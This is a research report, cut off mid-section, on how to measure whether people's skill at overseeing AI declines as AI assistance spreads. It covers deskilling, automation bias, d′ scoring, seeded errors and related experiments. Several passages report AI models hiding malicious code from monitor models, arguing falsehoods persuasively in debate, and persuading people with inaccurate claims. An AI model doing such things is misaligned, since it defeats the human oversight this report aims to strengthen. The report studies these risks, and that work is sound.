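# Measuring whether human capacity to oversee AI declines as assistance spreads

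## What does overseeing AI ask of people, and why might the ability fade?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Governments and companies rely heavily on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and the makers of chatbots tell their users to check important answers. Such rules assume that the person checking can tell sound work from faulty work. People keep that skill by using it, and AI now does much of the work that used to give them practice. If the skill is slipping across a profession or a country, the change may be too slow for anyone to notice from one year to the next without measuring it.

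### What overseers do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. It gives the example of an AI tool that reads medical scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient, a system designer follows its results across many patients in case its accuracy drifts, and a compliance officer reads patient reports and can require the developer to retrain the model. According to the paper, intervening takes both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. A hospital can grant the power quickly, but the understanding takes years to build.

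The most advanced AI systems, called frontier systems, have dedicated overseers at AI companies and public institutes. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the overseers' work as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the evidence they examine includes a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that they look for plain mistakes, actions nobody authorised, and signs that the system is following a strategy of its own. Other AI systems do much of the monitoring, and people step in when something looks wrong.

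All these jobs draw on oversight skill, the ability to notice when an AI system's output or behaviour is wrong and to judge it correctly.

### Scalable oversight

People already check some AI work that they could not produce or verify by themselves. Methods that help them do this are called scalable oversight. In one method, debate, a model argues both for and against an answer, and a human judge decides which case is stronger. In another, an assistant model criticises the output and a person weighs the criticism.

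Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a simple form of oversight in which people chat with an unreliable AI assistant. They gave participants specialist exam questions, and questions about a 5,000-word story with only five minutes to answer. People with the assistant beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own solo scores by up to 36. The results cover only four people on each task, but the design separates a person's unaided skill from their performance with the assistant, a distinction that matters a great deal for measuring decline. A 36-point gain is the result of the person and the tool working together, so it doesn't show how well the person would do alone after a year of relying on the tool.

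These methods still depend on human judgement. A model assigned the wrong side of a debate is under pressure to argue for a falsehood as convincingly as it can, and the judge has to recognise that the argument is wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an open research problem how to keep oversight reliable when people make systematic errors. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a frontier company using these methods in production.

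### The irony of automation

The worry that automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described process plants and aircraft cockpits where engineers had automated whatever they could, leaving the operator to watch the automatic controls and take over when they failed. Because operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, they need more skill than in ordinary running, but they have had little recent practice.

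An operator who could once move a plant smoothly to a new setting may, after a long period of monitoring, make it swing back and forth around the target as a beginner would. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that the reader once passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since.

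Asking the operator only to watch does not solve the problem. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making them keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

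Bainbridge also raised the concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations of operators would probably lack those skills. She gave no data for this, but comparing generations of operators could test it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users tire and approve without looking closely. They gather less evidence and doubt less, so those habits weaken, and newcomers may never build them. When the agent then does something harmful, the person in charge has neither followed what it did nor kept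 up the expertise to fix it.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that was absent from the chemical plants Bainbridge wrote about, which did not learn from their operators. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth, skimmable output, which the next overseer will find harder to doubt. This loop is still a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present no measurements of it.

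They also take up the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts over many steps, and its abilities change faster than people's habits can. This argument seems right about how difficult oversight is, but it is weaker as evidence of a lasting loss of ability, because it rests largely on users' own accounts and on a brain-recording study of people writing essays with AI. An engineer's account of a numbing afternoon of approvals describes her attention that afternoon, but it doesn't show what she could do without the tool the next morning.

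People who work at AI developers differ on how much the loss of coding skills matters. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. The company describes a "paradox of supervision," in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may weaken. One employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work alone. Another admitted to getting worse as an engineer but thought the skills would return if needed, and a third doubted that coding would ever go back to the way it was. Because these were volunteers answering their employer under their own names, the survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of any change in skill.

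The underlying disagreement is about how much of a job a person must be able to do to check it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that full manual skill is unnecessary. A programmer can forget a language's syntax and still oversee code, provided she can work out which conditions must always hold and how the program might fail. On this view, a fall in coding ability may signal a decline in oversight skill but does not prove one. Lin and colleagues also expect oversight to fail abruptly, because routine work goes smoothly until an anomaly exposes how little the overseer understands. They argue that such a threshold exists but have not measured one.

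### Four different problems

When a radiologist misses a bleed that the AI also missed, there are at least four possible explanations, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between them.

An overseer may have lost a skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. The best-known possible example comes from Polish colonoscopy clinics, where doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after AI use had become routine than they had before. Researchers should be able to detect deskilling by testing the same people without AI at two points in time.

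Or she may have trained with the AI from her first day and never learned to find such bleeds herself. This is failure to form skill. Testing her twice would not reveal it, because her score would be low both times. Only comparing her with people who trained earlier would. One of Anthropic's senior engineers said he could judge the model's answers because he had learned programming the hard way, and that he would worry more if he were starting now.

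A third possibility is that she could have found the bleed but took the lack of an alert to mean there was none. This would be automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, without enough checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time although information that would have exposed the problem was available to check. The pilots could still read their instruments. Bodkin and colleagues point to a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less. A sense of responsibility can change behaviour immediately, though it cannot restore a lost skill.

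Finally, she may have come to the case late and not known what had happened so far. Human-factors researchers would say she lacked situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over in seconds can't do that, however good he is, so the remedy is time to catch up rather than more practice.

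Of these four problems, only deskilling and failure to form skill are changes in skill, but automation bias and lost situation awareness can harm a patient just as badly. A hospital that counts missed bleeds in daily work will measure the combined effect of all four. To measure skill alone, it would have to switch the AI off and give the radiologist time to study the case.

### Getting worse, or falling behind

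Oversight can also weaken when people's skills stay the same but AI work becomes harder to check. This is a relative decline, as opposed to an absolute decline, in which people get worse at a fixed task.

AI has overtaken human experts on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, with no sign that the experts know less than before. By the World Economic Forum's figures, human experts answer about 65% correctly. GPT-4 managed 39% in late 2023, and the leading model reached roughly 94% by 2026. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the same kind of gap with AI models as overseers, measuring it on the Elo scale from chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker chess player can expect about one point in eleven games, chains of AI overseers succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other games. Success rates were lower at wider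 gaps. These results apply to human overseers only by analogy, but it is hard to dispute that oversight gets harder as the gap widens. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AI systems are also growing less transparent.

Quantity has the same effect, because reviewers who are as skilled as ever will still miss more if they have a tenth of the time for each page. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect there to be too much of it for humans to review long before any of it is too hard for experts to understand.

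People may catch fewer AI errors because their oversight skill has declined or because the errors have become harder to spot, and the two causes can look the same in the data. Researchers usually express changes in a population's ability in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people spread around the average. Men's heights in many countries have an SD of about 7 centimetres, so a man 7 centimetres above average is one SD above it and taller than about five men in six. Suppose that oversight skill follows a bell curve and that catching a certain kind of error takes skill two SDs above average. About 23 people in 1,000 can do it. If everyone's skill falls by 0.3 SD, or if skill stays the same and the errors become 0.3 SD harder to spot, the number drops to about 11. Anyone who only counts the errors people catch in the latest AI output will see the same fall in both cases. Yet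 the natural response to lost skill is more practice, while the natural response to harder work is better tools or less output per reviewer. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need some test material that stays the same from year to year.

### Whose skill?

Members of the public oversee AI whenever they decide whether to believe a chatbot. Professionals check AI work in their own field, as when a radiologist checks an AI's reading of a scan or a lawyer reviews AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. A much smaller group of specialists audits and monitors frontier systems.

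For the public, the natural unit of comparison is the cohort, meaning people born or trained in the same period. Pupils who left school in 2015 had no chatbot to help with essays, while many of those who left at 18 in 2026 have had one since they were about 14. Comparing these two cohorts at the same age is a way to look for failure to form skill. Professionals can be compared by year of training, and because many of them learned their trade before AI arrived, they may also have lost skills they once had, which is called deskilling.

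Specialists may not follow the same trend as either group. AI companies hire from among the most able people, and could go on finding excellent staff for years while the average fell. Or the heaviest users of AI could lose practice first while the public hardly changed. By Anthropic's account, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026, meaning that it did most of a task and a person supervised and approved the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. Both companies publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that none of these figures measures whether the staff understand that work.

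## Which skills does oversight need, and how can they be put into numbers?

AI companies could test whether their staff still understand the work they approve, but they would first have to decide what to test. Suppose an AI system has analysed a clinical trial and written a sixty-page report concluding that a drug works, and a statistician has to decide whether to sign it off.

### Seven parts of the skill

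The statistician needs to know the field, or she won't notice that the trial used ten times the usual dose. She has to read carefully enough to see that a table lists 412 patients where the text has 421, and understand the argument well enough to see where a conclusion doesn't follow from the results. She has to pick out the real errors among many things that look odd but are fine. Her confidence should match her accuracy, so that she asks a colleague when she is likely to be wrong. She needs the persistence to check page 55 as thoroughly as page 5. And if the AI system answers her questions with a fluent defence of a mistake, she has to resist being persuaded.

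A tester can examine each part separately:

| Part of the skill | A way to test it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Questions about the field, with AI switched off | Share answered correctly |
| Careful reading | A long text in which some figures contradict earlier ones | Share of contradictions found |
| Following an argument | Arguments with one invalid step | How often the reader marks the right step |
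| Spotting errors | A mixture of faulty and sound work | Hits and false alarms, combined into a score called d′ |
| Calibrated confidence | A percentage of certainty with every verdict | Gap between average certainty and share correct |
| Persistence | A long review with errors spread evenly through it | Change in detection from the first quarter to the last |
| Resistance to persuasion | An AI system that argues for the right verdict in some cases and the wrong one in others | Right verdicts abandoned, and wrong verdicts corrected |

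Nobody has yet combined all of this into a standard test. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no validated test of the full set of skills a person needs to control AI agents, including checking their work. Peh and colleagues are designing their own test for employers, so they have an interest in reporting this gap. Another review they cite found 16 "AI literacy" scales, only 3 of which tested what people could do.

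Of the seven parts, resistance to persuasion has some of the largest experiments behind it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. In most conversations, an AI system or a person tried to change someone's mind. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Their advantage seems to come from producing more text. They averaged 294 words a reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

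How listeners dealt with false claims matters more for oversight. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Knowing the issue may have helped a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less-informed ones. But a smaller lead over humans doesn't show how well knowledge protects people against the AI system itself. The listeners also had no duty to check what they heard, and a reviewer paid to find mistakes would probably do better. Most of the persuasive effect had gone when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again, typically ten months later, but by then a wrongly approved report would long have been in use.

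Researchers have studied persistence less. The most relevant work is theoretical. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions an AI system's claim one small check at a time. In one example, a conference organiser checks random entries in an AI-made schedule to decide whether it is free of conflicts. If one entry in twenty is wrong, an organiser who gives up after 10 checks has about a 40% chance of finding a problem, and one who carries on to 45 checks has about a 90% chance.

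But every further check gives the organiser another chance to make a mistake. If she misreads one entry in fifty and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict, a sound schedule will pass all 45 checks only about 40% of the time. If she misreads one in 200, it will pass about 80% of the time. So persistence helps only if the reviewer stays accurate as she tires. Zhang and colleagues include effort, mental load, expertise and fatigue in their model, but they have no human data on any of them, and their simulations use a second AI model in place of the human reviewer.

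A test of how well people follow an argument should include whole arguments as well as single steps. In experiments from 2020, each judge saw one step of an argument and decided whether it was valid. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### How much the overseer's own ability matters

A decline in human skill would matter less if a good enough method could make up for a weak overseer. Debate is one candidate, because it might expose mistakes that the judge would not have found alone.

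*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Participants picked which of two statements they thought was true. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of an AI model. Others questioned an AI adviser that the researchers had told to argue for one of the statements, sometimes the false one. Everyone then chose again.

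Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so part of the rise might come from people dropping a bad first answer and guessing. That is unlikely, because 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched away from it. People with a single adviser showed no such benefit, as 16 of 39 corrected a wrong answer and 18 of 41 gave up a right one.

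The adviser raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, but they were still right only about half the time. This is a reason to test confidence separately from accuracy, since a manager who asked these people how the review had gone would have been told it went well. After people read debates, their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Those who put it at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone who had read a debate on the question.

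People's prior beliefs still mattered after they had heard both sides of a debate. Carro and colleagues first asked about each topic in general, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. After a debate about a more specific question, people with the right general belief scored 70%, while those with the wrong one scored 44%, up from 20% before the debate. Each group had fewer than 50 members and the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

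The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. But they did not vary this gap directly, and their human judges benefited even though they were presumably the furthest below the debaters.

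*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used only AI judges, gives a better idea of what a judge has to do to benefit from a critic. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, and a weaker model judged whether the answers were right. In some runs the judge saw only the strong model's defense of its answer. In others it also saw a response from a critic, which could agree or disagree. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, although a simpler prompt halved the gain in one of them. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

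In the pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's claims for itself. In the pairings that did not gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims and take them on trust. Without a critic, one of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%. A judge's ability to solve the problems itself did not predict whether it would gain.

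Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so they cannot say which condition matters more. If their result carries over to people, though, a habit of checking is part of the skill, and someone who stops checking after getting a second opinion may gain nothing from it. A test could record whether reviewers tried to verify a claim as well as whether they reached the right verdict.

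Engels found that how much additional ability helps an AI overseer depends on the task. In debate, the 51.7% success rate at a 400-point gap is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. More capable models were better judges, but they were no better at misleading judges when they acted as debaters. In another game, one model hid a malicious function in a program and a second model searched for it. Greater ability helped the hiding model much more than the searching model, mainly because more capable models more often produced sabotage that worked.

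In a simple counting game, differences in ability had no effect on a model's performance below a certain minimum. Above it, performance improved steadily with ability until the model had found the perfect strategy. Human oversight may or may not follow the same curve. If it does, reviewers with more skill than the task requires could lose some of it without any visible effect, and begin to fail only as they lost more. To detect the early loss, a test would need cases hard enough that even good reviewers miss some.

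### Hits, false alarms and d′

A test has to count both the faulty pieces of work a reviewer flags (hits) and the sound pieces they flag (false alarms), because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything.

This happens in practice, at least with AI reviewers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five AI models to review restaurant recommendations. Some contained a planted mistake, such as a restaurant that was over the customer's budget, and the evidence of the mistake was always visible. The models rejected 99% to 100% of the faulty recommendations. But one model also rejected 58% of the sound ones, and this rose to 96% when a recommendation came with a detailed account of the checks behind it. Anyone who counted only hits would have rated this model nearly perfect, even when it was rejecting almost every sound recommendation. The detailed accounts hardly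 affected the two strongest models.

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that affect such results. Sensitivity is how different faulty and sound work look to the reviewer. The threshold is how much doubt she needs before she flags something. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

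Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound work equally often has a d′ of 0, whether she flags a tenth of all the work or nearly all of it.

In the model behind the formula, each piece of work looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and faulty work looks more suspicious on average. Her impressions of sound and faulty work form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. She flags any work that looks more suspicious than her threshold. More skill moves the peaks apart, while a change of mood or policy only moves the threshold. If the curves have clearly different widths, researchers need a modified version of the measure.

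*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a worked example from a simulated organisation. Without their automated checker, reviewers catch 50% of errors and raise false alarms on 5% of sound work, so their d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. With the checker, they catch 91.1% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Since z(91.1%) is 1.348, their d′ rises to 1.348 + 1.645, or 2.993.

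Now suppose the reviewers lose practice and their unaided d′ falls to 1.3. At 5% false alarms, z(hit rate) must be 1.3 − 1.645, or −0.345, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 36.5%. Out of every 1,000 errors they would miss 635 instead of 500. The result looks very different if their threshold has moved at the same time:

| Reviewers working without the checker | d′ | False alarms | Errors caught |
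|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss of skill | 1.645 | 5% | 50% |
| Before, but quicker to flag | 1.645 | 20% | 79% |
| After the loss of skill | 1.3 | 5% | 36.5% |
| After, and quicker to flag | 1.3 | 20% | 68% |

If an organisation told its reviewers to be more suspicious while their skill was declining, the share of errors they caught could rise from 50% to 68%. Managers would take this for progress, and would discover the decline only by counting how much sound work the reviewers now sent back. A test would need many cases to measure a decline in skill of this size reliably.

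Overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI tools that recommend a decision with tools that help people weigh hypotheses. It argues that users can perform equally well with either but make different kinds of mistakes. With the hypothesis-based tools, people's thresholds stayed close to where they were without AI.

The formula doesn't work when someone gets a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers commonly correct for this, as Chen and colleagues did, by adding half a case to the number flagged and one to the total. A reviewer who found all 20 planted errors would then have a hit rate of 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

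The same measure, d′, also works for resistance to persuasion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases in which a person's first decision differs from the AI system's recommendation. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting incorrect advice counts as a false alarm. Someone who always gives way and someone who never does both have a d′ of 0, which is appropriate because neither distinguishes good advice from bad. This makes d′ a better target for training than resistance alone, since a reviewer who rejected all advice would score highly on resistance.

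### Seeded errors

To calculate any of these rates, a tester has to know which cases are faulty. In everyday work nobody knows, because most errors that reviewers miss stay undiscovered. The worst errors may also be too rare to count. Gan and Gan recommend seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted in work that experts have otherwise verified.

Other fields already do something similar. Software engineers have planted faults in programs since the 1970s to see whether their tests would find them, and American nuclear reactor operators must practise simulated emergencies every year. Gan and Gan suggest planting errors in scientific analyses by AI systems: an unsuitable statistical test, a flipped plus or minus sign, or an overlap between a model's training and test data.

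The testers would verify a set of analyses, plant an error in some of them, and give the mixture to reviewers who had never seen it. The share of untouched analyses that reviewers flag as faulty is the false-alarm rate. The testers would also ask reviewers to locate each error, because a suspicious reviewer can reject a faulty analysis for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues did this with their AI reviewers and found that in 98% of catches, the reviewer named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

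Seeded errors measure only how well people find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every flipped sign may still miss invented data. Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. For example, the hidden functions in Engels's sabotage game only had to get past automated tests and another model, and they were often obvious to a human reader. A high score on simple seeded errors would be weak evidence that a reviewer could find errors an AI system had reason to conceal.

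Experts may have missed a mistake in an analysis they judged sound. A reviewer who finds it would then be marked down for a false alarm, so someone should review the flags on supposedly sound work before scoring them. People who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual. Hospitals or companies could avoid this by planting errors in routine work, as long as they were sure to remove them before anyone acted on them.

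### Does unaided skill matter if the tool is always there?

One objection is that people will have their AI tools with them, so a test should let them use the tools. Few people mind if accountants can't do long division without a calculator. Peh and colleagues summarise research from the 1980s which found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching did not harm pupils' pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade (about age nine or ten). The SAT, the American college admission test, began to allow calculators in 1994. Peh and colleagues also cite evidence that working well with AI is a separate ability from working well alone. If so, a company that selected its overseers only by unaided tests would pass over some of the best ones.

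The objection is right that assisted performance is the best measure of how many errors an organisation catches today, while its tools are working, but it is a poor measure of how people's own skills are changing.

The example from Gan and Gan shows why. In their model the reviewers and the checker contribute independent information, so the squares of their d′ values add. The reviewers' d′ of 1.645 gives 2.71 and the checker's gives 6.25, so the combined d′ is the square root of 8.96, or 2.993. If the reviewers' d′ drops to 1.3, the combined d′ is still 2.82. Detection with the checker falls only from 91% to 88%, while detection without it falls from 50% to 36.5%. An organisation that tested only assisted performance would see a drop of three percentage points, which it might easily attribute to chance.

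The more capable the AI, the less a person's score when using it shows a decline in their own skill. Peh and colleagues call the share of a test that AI can pass by itself the "AI floor". Suppose AI alone gets 80% of the questions right, and a person's own skill counts only on the remaining 20%. Someone who could answer half of those correctly would score 90%. If she could later answer only 30% of them, she would still score 86%. Peh and colleagues therefore measure people's understanding of the work with the AI switched off, even though their test is of working with AI.

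When a checking tool stops working, the weaknesses it hid in reviewers' own checking start to matter. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, an organisation with an excellent checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked and 21.5% when it first failed. A visible failure at least warns people. It would be worse if the checker kept running after the work had changed so much that it could no longer judge it, because reviewers would still assume that anything it didn't flag was correct.

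The person and the tool can also make the same error, for example if both rely on the same faulty reference, or if the person learned what normal work looks like from the tool's output. The second check then adds little, and the sum of squares overstates how well they do together. Peh and colleagues cite a review of many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but often did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. *Beyond AI advice* found that combining separate judgements by a person and an AI gives more accurate results than showing the person the AI's advice. So unaided judgement can be useful even while the tool is working, provided people form it before they see the AI's answer.

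How much unaided skill an organisation needs depends on its alternatives. Gan and Gan accept that it may need very little if it can safely stop work until the tool is repaired, or if it has a second checker that fails for different reasons. A publisher can postpone a book, but a hospital can't safely stop in the middle of an operation, and no organisation will stop work to repair a tool if it doesn't know the tool has failed.

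Gan and Gan propose testing the people alone, the tool alone and the two together, all on the same kind of cases. If the reviewers in their example caught only 85% of errors with the checker instead of 91.1%, the combined d′ of reviewers and checker would be about 2.68, and its square 7.2. Subtracting the reviewers' own 2.71 leaves about 4.5, although the checker could have added 6.25. The shortfall may arise because the reviewers and the checker overlap in what they detect, or because of automation bias. To find out which, the organisation could look at the errors that the checker missed. If reviewers catch many of these when working alone but let them through when the checker is on, they still have the skill but have stopped using it.

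## Do people lose unaided skill when they work with AI?

People who have just used an AI system often do worse without it than people who never had it. In the better-controlled experiments, the difference is fairly small and is largest among those who let the AI supply the answers. The evidence on experienced professionals is mixed. Doctors in four Polish clinics found fewer growths in unaided examinations after the clinics introduced AI, while doctors in Norway and Japan found about as many as before. Few of these studies tested whether people could find a mistake, so most provide only indirect evidence about oversight skill.

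### Ten minutes with an assistant

The largest experiments are also among the shortest. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments. In the first, participants worked through 15 increasingly difficult fraction problems, starting with problems like 5/6 − 1/3. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used AI solved 57% and the others solved 74%.

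Part of that gap came from the way the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still solve 3 by copying from the AI. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with three easy problems before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that vanished when the AI did, in case the disappearance itself discouraged people. Among the 585 people they analysed, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%, a difference of 0.20 SD (margin of error from 0.03 to 0.36). This estimate is better than the first experiment's and less than half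 as large.

The third experiment used reading questions from SAT practice material. The AI group answered five questions with AI and then three without it. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%, a gap of 0.42 SD among 168 people. This is the most relevant of the three experiments because careful reading is part of oversight skill. However, participants only answered questions about a passage and were not asked to look for errors in it.

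Hardly anyone forgets how to do fractions in ten minutes, so something other than lost skill must explain much of the effect. Reduced effort may be one reason, since participants could skip problems and knew that their pay did not depend on their answers. The AI groups skipped 20% of the final problems in the first experiment, 10% in the second and 8% in the third, which tested reading. The control groups skipped 11%, 7% and 1%, and the difference in the second experiment could be chance. On the problems they did not skip, the AI groups' success rates were about 71%, 79% and 83%, compared with 83%, 83% and 90% for the control groups. Skipping therefore accounts for some of the gap, but not all of it. The control groups had also had more practice, since they had just done all the earlier problems themselves.

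Liu and colleagues suggest that people find their own pace discouraging after watching AI solve problems in seconds. If so, the experiments don't show whether the effect would wear off by the next morning or grow as people get used to instant answers.

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI at all, solved 89%, well above the control group. The assistant is unlikely to have improved the fraction skills of people who didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, in ways that three easy screening problems did not pick up. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less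 motivated, so these differences don't establish that answers do harm while hints don't.

### Learning something for the first time

A fairer comparison assigns people at random to different kinds of help. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) did this with high school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students whose chatbot guided them towards the solution instead of giving it to them did not suffer the same harm in the exam. The exam tested material the students had just practised, so the result shows how much they learned from those lessons and is only weak evidence of their general ability in mathematics.

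Adults with years of experience can show the same pattern when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

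Anthropic, which supported the research, gives average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. That is a large difference (0.74 SD), but with only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little to gain from this result. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

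The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned to debug by making mistakes. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while a typical programmer with AI ran into one. The researchers had not preregistered the comparison between types of question, and it rests on a few questions in one quiz. But it is the closest any of the experiments with AI comes to a direct test of oversight skill.

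Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings. Four people who left all the coding to the AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven people who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors scored 65%, about as well as the programmers without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between answer-seekers and hint-seekers.

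Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to work unaided used AI anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use AI. If some of them used a chatbot anyway, the experiments may have underestimated the difference between the groups.

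How long such gaps last is less clear. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of it. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those who had worked without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%, and the share of AI users who could not recall any line had risen from 24% to 41%. The students without AI had spent longer on the work, nearly twice as long on one task, and people naturally remember what they typed themselves. Still, programmers who can't remember their own code after two days are poorly placed to answer for it.

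The students and programmers in these studies were still learning, so the results are evidence about whether people fail to form skills when they work with AI. Testing whether people lose skills requires studying those who were already proficient.

### The colonoscopy dispute

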